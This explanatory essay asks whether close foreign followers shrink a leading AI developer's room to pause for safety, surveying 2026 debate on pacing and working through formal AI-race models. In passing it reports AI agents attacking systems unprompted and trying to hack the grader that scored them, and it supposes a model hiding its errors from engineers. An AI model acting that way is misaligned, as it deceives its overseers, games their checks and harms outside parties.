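# Do credible national followers shrink a leading AI developer's room to pause for safety?

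## What do a lead, a credible follower and a pause mean?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers in other countries, above all China, trail them by some months. Many people at the leading companies now think they may have to slow down for safety, and that competition makes this hard. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing AI development. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Some of that pressure comes from rivals at home and some from abroad. People disagree about how much the pressure from abroad limits a leading developer, and about whether the world would be safer without it.

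Suppose a US developer tests its best model and finds that the model sometimes hides its own errors from the engineers who check its work. The engineers think they need six months to understand the fault and train it out, and they would rather not build anything stronger in the meantime. A Chinese developer is some months behind. The argument is about gaps like this one, which fall between two extremes. The US developer could pause, fix the fault and still be first if the Chinese developer were ten years behind, but with a gap of one week, a six-month pause would give the lead to a company that may not know about the fault.

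One claim is that the closer followers are, the less time a leader can spend on safety before another developer overtakes it. The rival claim, the counterweight case, is that capable followers make it harder for one developer to act recklessly, because strong rivals limit what a leader can do.

Both claims turn up in current debate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, makes a hopeful version of the margin argument, holding that America has enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal on his weblog that supports the counterweight argument. It says that the lab with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier research and that everyone else should have access to it, which would among other things avoid "a dangerous power imbalance".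 The claims can both be true, because a follower who draws close leaves a cautious leader less time and may also limit what a less cautious leader can do.

### Lead

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or unreleased. The leader is the developer with the most capable systems or, where stated, the country that hosts it. Its lead is the number of months it is ahead of a named rival. If the lead is six months, the rival's best system today is about as good as the leader's best system was six months ago.

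That number is uncertain because outsiders can usually test only released models, and the published gap is wrong if either company has a stronger model internally. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks on which capabilities, by how much and for how long a developer must be ahead to count as leading. A follower might be two months behind at writing software and a year behind at running experiments. If the danger comes from only one of those abilities, the relevant gap is the one in that ability, not the average.

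It also matters who the rival is. A domestic rival is a competing developer in the leader's own country. A national follower is a developer or programme in another country that is backed or favoured by its own state and trails the frontier. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the US companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by holding back together but neither wants to hold back alone. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy writer Samuel Hammond, who says that US companies feel locked into such a dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China.

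A US company might be two weeks ahead of a domestic rival and eight months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer. If it wants to stay first, it can pause alone for only two weeks. The US government can make the full eight months available by ordering all US companies to pause at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that such an order would take almost no time to set up. National followers therefore matter most when a whole country pauses, because a domestic rival will usually catch up first with a company that pauses alone.

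A lead in compute is a separate kind of lead. Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems, which in practice means specialised chips, housed in data centres by the hundred thousand. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that compute was the only major input on which China meaningfully lagged, and attributed the lag to weakness in domestic chip manufacturing. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also distinguishes a lead in "model intelligence" from access to advanced compute, and treats that access as a major factor in who leads in model intelligence.

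The distinction matters for a pause because a model lead is the current gap between two developers, while compute strongly affects how fast each can progress. Suppose a leader pauses for some months and a rival catches up. If the leader has ten times the rival's compute, it may well pull ahead again after it restarts. If the two have equal compute, the leader has probably lost its lead for good.

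### Pausing and pacing

A pause is a deliberate halt, for safety reasons, to developing or releasing more capable systems. That "or" covers two quite different acts.

A developer can halt training, which means it stops improving its most capable models, including those it uses only in house, but keeps selling its existing ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could impose this simply by requiring companies to spend all their compute running existing models for outside customers. The group admits that some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data for later and human engineers would still find ways to make the models cheaper to run.

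A developer can also finish a model and withhold the release, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it locked down a model named Astra. Mowshowitz insists on distinguishing this from stopping development, with good reason, because the two can change the lead in opposite directions. A developer that halts training makes no progress while rivals catch up, and those rivals can still use and study its released model. A developer that withholds a release may keep using the model internally to build the next one, so its true lead can grow while its visible lead shrinks. Withholding a release also does little for the engineers in the opening case, who worry about building a successor with the help of a model that hides its errors.

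Pacing means running development below its maximum speed without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this does not mean halting training; he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) sorts the proposals into three types: input limits, which restrict the compute or other resources that go into improving AI; safety gates, which a developer must pass before continuing; and speed limits, which cap progress in a given period. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a small example of a speed limit, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI.

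The line between slowing down and pausing is blurry. A safety gate that a developer can't pass is a pause for as long as the developer keeps failing. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and one could call that a short halt or a slow pace. But people on both sides care a good deal about the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is nowhere near enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the developers to people driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car.

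### Two things that change the speed

A lead measured in months is hard to reason about because leaders and followers don't move at a steady speed. Two processes in particular make their speeds vary.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In the weak form, AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose the direction. In the full form, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as one possible future, the systems design and build their own successors and people mostly supervise. In either form, the leader's next three months may contain more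 progress than its last three did. If so, a lead that stays constant in months grows in capability, and a pause gives up more progress than one of the same length would have earlier.

Distillation helps the follower. The follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, collects the answers (ideally with the reasoning written out), and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the technique has ordinary uses, such as turning a developer's own large models into cheaper ones, but that competitors can use it to gain abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent work. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), agree on both points in a joint advisory about Chinese developers' use of distillation.

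A follower that relies on distillation, though, moves fast only while there is a better model to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that Chinese developers might keep up with US models by learning from them but still be unable to take the lead if the US models stopped improving.

### The test for a credible follower

A follower is credible if the leader has to take it into account before pausing. It must meet three conditions. It has compute that the leader's government cannot take away by blocking exports or closing accounts, it could reach the leader's present capability within the length of a plausible pause, and it intends to continue development while the leader pauses.

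A follower can catch up without overtaking the leader. Once it has a system as capable as the one that worried the leader, the leader's restraint no longer keeps that capability out of the world, even if the follower makes no further progress.

How long a follower takes to catch up with a paused leader depends on the follower's speed as well as the size of the lead. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *r* be the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of the leader's earlier speed. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in *L*/*r* months. People often confuse this catch-up time with the lead itself. The AI Futures Project, for instance, puts the raw US lead over China at about four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because so much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. Those figures imply an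 *r* of between one third and two thirds.

Pacing changes the sum. If the leader keeps moving at a fraction *p* of its old speed, the gap closes by only *r* − *p* each month, and the follower draws level after *L*/(*r* − *p*) months. A leader nine months ahead that drops to half speed, against a follower moving at the leader's old speed, stays in front for eighteen months. If the follower can manage only half speed itself, the gap never closes. (All of this assumes constant speeds, which recursive self-improvement would upset.)

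Now take three invented followers. One is three months behind the leader and one is nine months behind; both have large data centres and a domestic supply of chips, and both mean to continue. The last is three years behind and buys its chips abroad. For a full stop by the leader, the catch-up times are:

| Follower | At half the leader's old speed | At the same speed | At one and a half times that speed |
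|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 9 months behind | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 years behind | 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |

The three-month follower is credible at every speed in the table if the leader pauses for the six-month repair in the opening case, but at none of them if the repair takes three weeks. Whether a country is a credible follower therefore depends partly on how long the leader wants to pause.

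A follower nine months behind is the hardest case. If it moves at the leader's old speed, it will still be three months behind when the six-month pause ends. The leader stays first but has lost two thirds of its margin, and if another fault turns up the following spring, the follower will be only three months behind. If the follower moves 1.5 times as fast as the leader did, it draws level on the last day of the pause. It could move that fast because it knows which approaches worked and can distil the leader's released models. It may equally well be slower than the leader was, since it may have less compute and will find nothing new to copy once the leader stops.

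The follower that is three years behind isn't credible, whatever its government intends, because it would have to move six times as fast as the leader did, on chips that another country can refuse to sell. The main way around this is to steal a copy of the leader's model, which would close the three-year gap in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against a determined state. Even after a theft, the follower would need chips to run the model at scale, and many more to improve on it.

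Intention is the hardest condition for outsiders to check. If the three-month follower hears about the fault, finds the same one in its own model and stops too, it is no longer a credible follower for this pause, even though it is as close as before and still has all its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow a US slowdown out of its own interest in safe development. But the leader has to decide whether to stop before it knows what the follower will do. It may struggle to find out even afterwards, since Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

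## Why would a lead give a developer time for safety?

Making an AI system safe takes time, and some of the work has to wait until the system, or something very like it, exists. A leader can pause for roughly the length of its lead before anyone overtakes it. The argument is that the leader would use this time for safety, so close followers, by shortening the lead, would reduce the safety work it does.

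The argument also requires that losing the lead be worse than cutting the safety work short, an assumption people seldom state. Otherwise the leader could keep pausing after a follower had passed it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls slowing down without falling behind "burning a lead", and staying stopped although others will pass "dropping out of the race". A developer might drop out because it refuses to destroy humanity itself, even if someone else is going to do it anyway.

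Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains why the company thinks losing the lead to China would be so bad. Anthropic expects the political system that builds the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use, and it fears automated repression if that system is China's. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, the R1-0528 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for US models. Anthropic competes with these developers, and the DeepSeek model dates from 2025. The test measured how easily people could misuse the model, so it is weak evidence about who would better handle a different danger, a model that hides its errors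 from its own engineers.

### What the time is for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he thought a pause made little sense then, and that he always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so slowing down to work on those dangers felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

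By September 2026, Amodei had examples of AI systems misbehaving to study. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.

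He also thinks there is less time left, because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer as it does more of the work of building its successors. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

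Nobody has a good measure of how much risk a month of this research removes, so the figure of a year or two is a judgement. If, as the reasoning behind it suggests, a pause in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing and one now would achieve a lot, the value of a month depends on when the leader pauses. A leader that pauses too early studies models too weak to show the behaviour that matters, and uses up a lead it may want later.

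The AI Futures Project has considered when a leading developer should pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* advises a developer with little time beyond its own lead to save much of its pause for late in development, when people are about to hand over important work to the AI systems, and to accept some risk of losing control earlier. That risk could be substantial if the methods for containing untrusted systems stop working before the pause. A developer with years to spare wouldn't have to take this risk.

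Carlsmith adds that AI systems may do most of the alignment research, since human researchers are too scarce and too slow. More research would then get done each month, but the number of months available would still matter.

### How the idea of spending a lead developed

The idea predates the present race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that developers who share their methods end up closer together, so a front-runner that might have paused near the end to put safety measures in place may no longer have time to do so. He weighed this against the benefits of openness, including a smaller chance that a single group ends up with all the power.

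Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to China in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety. He thought the worst case was a tight race through an intelligence explosion, with each side dropping all caution for fear of the other. He wanted the US to have a large enough lead to use part of it for extra alignment work. This was a forecast about systems that didn't exist at the time.

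*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, presents the choice as a story with two endings. The leading US company finds evidence that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts the model down, goes back to an older one and rebuilds with systems whose reasoning people can read. Two months would hardly be enough for that, so the US government also gives the company the computing power of its domestic rivals. Even this ending is a bad one, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

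In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, made the amount of time explicit. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sorts the possible futures by how much political will there is to slow down:

| Plan | Who makes the time | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
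| B | The US government, by protecting and extending the lead of US companies | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending much of its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a few concerned employees do what they can | Almost none |

A credible follower matters most in Plans B and C, where the leader can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. In Plan A, the main followers have also agreed to slow down, and in Plan D, the leader wouldn't pause even if it were years ahead.

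The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has defended a version of Plan C as a fallback. His post *Against SURA* (2026) discusses the advice to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which people at the leading companies would quit and warn the world. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and objects to people who campaign only for SURA. If no global pause comes, he wants the more careful companies to have a joint lead over the careless ones. They would build very powerful AI early, work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before the others beat them. A walkout by careful people would undermine this plan because it needs them to be in front.

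### Can a leader stop for as long as its lead?

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he called the objection that China will jump ahead if the US slows itself down "absolutely correct". *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he considered slowing down basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

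So his view of China was much the same before and after he came out for slowing down. He changed his mind because AI had sped up and because of the swarm incident, which both affect how badly developers need the time. He uses the lead only to judge how much time they can have.

The ceiling is rough because a follower may change speed once the leader stops. *America First* describes it as plausible that pacing in the US would also slow open models (which anyone can download) from the rest of the world, but calls this speculation.

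A leader may also misjudge its lead. *Please Don’t Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which China, not the US, is ahead. China's released models seem about six months beyond the US frontier, but the few remaining informants report rumours that far better ones are nearing completion. American officials can't tell how far behind they are, and the leader in such a race can't tell how far ahead it is either.

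If a leader pauses for eight months because it thinks it is eight months ahead, but its lead is only four, a follower moving at the leader's old speed will overtake it halfway through. A leader that underestimates its lead will rush its safety work unnecessarily. The leader can avoid being overtaken by watching the follower and restarting when the gap gets too small, but that takes good intelligence about unreleased models. Without it, a cautious leader would probably plan for the shortest lead it considers likely, and pause for less time than it really has.

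Theft is harder to plan for. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by copying models or stealing research secrets. Parrack wants companies to use some of the time from a slowdown to improve their security, so the risk of theft doesn't straightforwardly count against slowing down.

Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks the US lead over China in compute, which he puts at about nine to one, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. Moving fast also causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A more careful developer might have progressed just as quickly. This is a good argument for modest caution,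 but a developer would have to avoid many accidents to make up for a six-month halt.

### Would the leader spend it on safety?

A developer with a long lead can use it to make its systems safe or to make money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can worsen the risks, but points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is currently winning. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf concludes that someone outside the industry should set the pace.

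Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI research can help estimate how much time a developer sets aside for safety. Häggström said the inadequacy of this offer left him nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the capabilities that worry him, so the waits would total twelve weeks.

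The AI Futures Project has tried to model the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. All these figures have wide margins of error.

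The same group estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, so four weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The lead limits the leader only when the leader wants to pause for longer than the lead allows. If a leader with an eight-month lead would use only one month of it for safety work, a follower that narrows the gap to six months doesn't reduce that work.

A developer may, however, decide how long to pause based on the size of its lead. One that will risk an eighth of its lead would pause for a month if it were eight months ahead, and for two weeks if it were four months ahead. Anthropic has made one of its safety pledges depend on whether it has a lead, so at least one company thinks this way. But a company acting alone has to worry about its domestic rivals first, and Anthropic may be offering 14 days because of OpenAI.

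### Is any lead long enough?

Lifland thinks that even if the leader used its whole lead for safety, it would fall far short of the time needed. Amodei wants to make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and he says the US lead over China "is nowhere near that long". He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the safety research. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

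In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), developers stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, in case they are not trustworthy, and have them work on alignment for about ten years. Nobody's lead over a rival is close to that long, so the plan depends on a deal.

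Alexander would want to finish the work within a decade or two, even if a deal allowed more time, because arms control agreements tend to fall apart after a while. A country might also hide about 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A lead could much more easily provide the extra year or two that Amodei estimates, which matches the lead Anthropic wants. In May Anthropic said that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping Chinese developers from distilling US models. It put the existing lead at "at least several months". On these figures, the US lead isn't yet long enough to provide the time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, and whether it becomes long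 enough depends a good deal on whether the controls work.

A few months might still be worth having. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and Aschenbrenner similarly says that every month matters. If each month of research removes a little more risk, then each month of lead lost to a follower does some harm. But some safety work helps only once it is finished. If engineers need six months to train out a fault, and a half-finished repair leaves the model as dangerous as before, then a developer with a nine-month lead can lose two months and still finish the repair, but one with a seven-month lead can't.

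If Lifland is right about the years, even a follower three years behind is close enough to make a lead insufficient. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the US should resume as slowly as it can without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. The length of the lead would matter a great deal at that point.

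### Does trying to get a lead speed up the race?

Another reason Anthropic wants to be well ahead is that it expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models sooner, without prudent safety measures. It also expects such a race to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve some of that pressure even if nobody formally paused.

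The difficulty is getting a lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees little practical difference between Alexander's fallback and an openly nationalist call for America to win. Under either, he argues, the people who consider themselves the good guys should accelerate so that they have room to do good things before the bad guys catch up. He grants that Alexander's version is wiser in tone and well-intentioned. Carlsmith makes the related point that a leader has only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone is racing, some of them to get a lead they can use up on safety.

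Amodei says Anthropic wants to set an example that other companies will copy, and denies that its strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build the unsafe kind. He says setting an example works best when Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a competition over safety, and because he finds its safety standards woefully inadequate.

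These objections apply best to a leader that gets ahead by going faster. Most of what Anthropic asks for in *2028* would widen the gap by holding the follower back, which needn't bring dangerous systems closer. But holding the follower back may still provoke it. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, according to which Chinese leaders who believed that US companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A leader facing such a threat might not feel free to use its lead to slow down.

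How much of this racing is necessary depends on what each side expects of the other. Carlsmith thinks the race may be less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In his hypothetical example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose extinction is worth nothing, a world led by one's own country is worth *U*, and a world led by the rival is worth *T*. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.5*U*, while holding back lets the rival win and is worth 0.4*T*. Any government that prefers its own leadership will rush. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5*U*, but holding back gives a 90% chance of survival in a world that Carlsmith places somewhere between the other two. If that world's value is the midpoint, holding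 back is worth 0.9 × (*U* + *T*)/2, and rushing is better only if *U* is more than nine times *T*.

On these numbers, a government would rush against a rival that was holding back only if it thought a world led by that rival would be very bad. Carlsmith doesn't claim that restraint is the better choice on the real numbers, and he warns that one side may not believe in the danger at all, in which case it will rush regardless. But if a government races for a lead because it assumes its rival will rush, it may cause the race it expected.

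## What do formal models say about closer and more numerous rivals?

Carlsmith's example has two equal rivals, so it can't show what difference a lead makes. In other models, one rival has a lead or the number of rivals varies, and each chooses what serves its own interest. These models contain almost no data about real developers, but they are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises and which premise it depends on.

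### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the other teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome.

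A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *S*. The follower can win only by dropping enough precautions to make up the margin, which means going just below *S* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *S* − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *S* and the follower gets *S*(1 − *e*). The follower will let the leader win as long as

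*S*(1 − *e*) ≥ *S* − Δ, or more simply *S* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The follower could win at a safety level of 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1, the same as it would get by standing aside (0.5 × 0.2). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win at just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2, which is more than the 0.12 it would get by standing aside. If the margin halves to 0.2, the leader's safety level halves to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

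| Leader's margin | Safety level at enmity 0.4 | At enmity 0.8 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

This supports the claim that closer followers leave less room for safety, but only once the margin falls below a threshold. At an enmity of 0.8, a follower that cuts the margin from 1.2 to 0.9 leaves the leader's safety level at its maximum. Reducing enmity helps as much as increasing the margin. A leader with a margin of 0.2 can double its safety level either by doubling the margin or by halving the follower's enmity.

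One unit of capability is what a team gives up by going from no precautions to total safety, so if total safety took ten months, a margin of 0.4 would be a four-month lead. At an enmity of 1, the leader could spend exactly those four months on safety, which matches Amodei's limit. At an enmity of 0.8, it could spend five months, because the follower also wants the AI to work and so won't drop every precaution to get ahead.

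### Why the nearest rival matters most

Suppose a third team joins the race, and the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team 0.5 and the third 0.3, all with an enmity of 0.8. The leader's margin over the second team is 0.4, so its safety level is 0.5. The third team would need a safety level below −0.1 to win, which is impossible. If its capability rises to 0.45, it could win by dropping almost all precautions, but its AI would then nearly always cause a disaster, so it does better by letting the leader win. The leader's safety level stays at 0.5 unless the third team passes the second. If the third team reaches 0.7, the leader's margin shrinks to 0.2 and its safety level falls to 0.25.

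So a national follower in third place, behind a domestic rival, doesn't affect how careful the leader is. This matters especially for a US company, since its nearest rival is usually another US company.

This result depends on every team having the same enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues assume for simplicity and mention that one could relax. If enmities differ, the same reasoning as before implies that the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* for each follower, using that follower's margin and enmity. Suppose a domestic rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The domestic rival would let the leader be completely safe, since 0.2/0.2 is 1. The foreign rival limits the leader to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, even though it is twice as far behind. Enmity here means how much the follower would hate to see the leader win, and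 the leader's feelings about the follower don't enter the formula. If Chinese leaders expect an American victory to be a catastrophe for China, then China may constrain a US company more than a closer domestic rival does.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the danger averaged over possible capabilities, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability decides the race, and if it is small, a team can win by cutting corners on safety. The average margin between first and second place is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. When capabilities are known, extra teams add danger because one of them is likely to turn out close to the leader. Once the leader's actual margin is known, the number of teams makes no further difference.

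The results also depend on what the teams know. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams greatly increase the danger when cutting corners can win the race (μ = 1). When skill matters much more (μ = 5), they don't increase the danger if no team knows its own or any rival's capability, and they slightly reduce it if each team knows only its own. In that last case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a five-team race.

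Teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead, because they can't tell whether cutting a corner would help. Armstrong and colleagues call this result surprising. In 2013 they thought this lack of information was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. It fits today's developers less well, because they can test one another's released models. For those models, the bottom row of the table is the most realistic.

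### How much does a small lead decide?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, therefore let the weaker side win sometimes. They have two states, and a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

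e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is 5, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time, and if *m* is 50, it wins 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races, in which a small lead in score does more to determine who wins, are usually more dangerous. Cutting corners raises a state's score slightly, and if that hardly changes its chance of winning, the risk isn't worth taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results on nuclear fission early in the work on the bomb, when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Secrecy and spending increased as that uncertainty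 fell.

They also find that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drop precautions to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the main illustration, making capabilities public rather than keeping them private makes the race more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below that. The finding that too much information is dangerous therefore applies mainly to races in which a tiny lead decides the outcome.

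The space race illustrates how learning that a rival is close can make a country speed up. Before October 1957, the US government underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and was in no hurry with its own. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower made the delayed Vanguard project a priority again, and the first American satellite followed four months later. In the missile race, the harm came from not knowing the rival's position. The US wrongly believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

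Another of their changes makes followers matter more by counting the loser's precautions towards overall safety, since a losing project can also cause an accident, for instance in a failed test. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.8 and neither state knows either side's capability, both choose a safety level 40% lower than they would if only the winner's precautions counted (unless they were already at the maximum).

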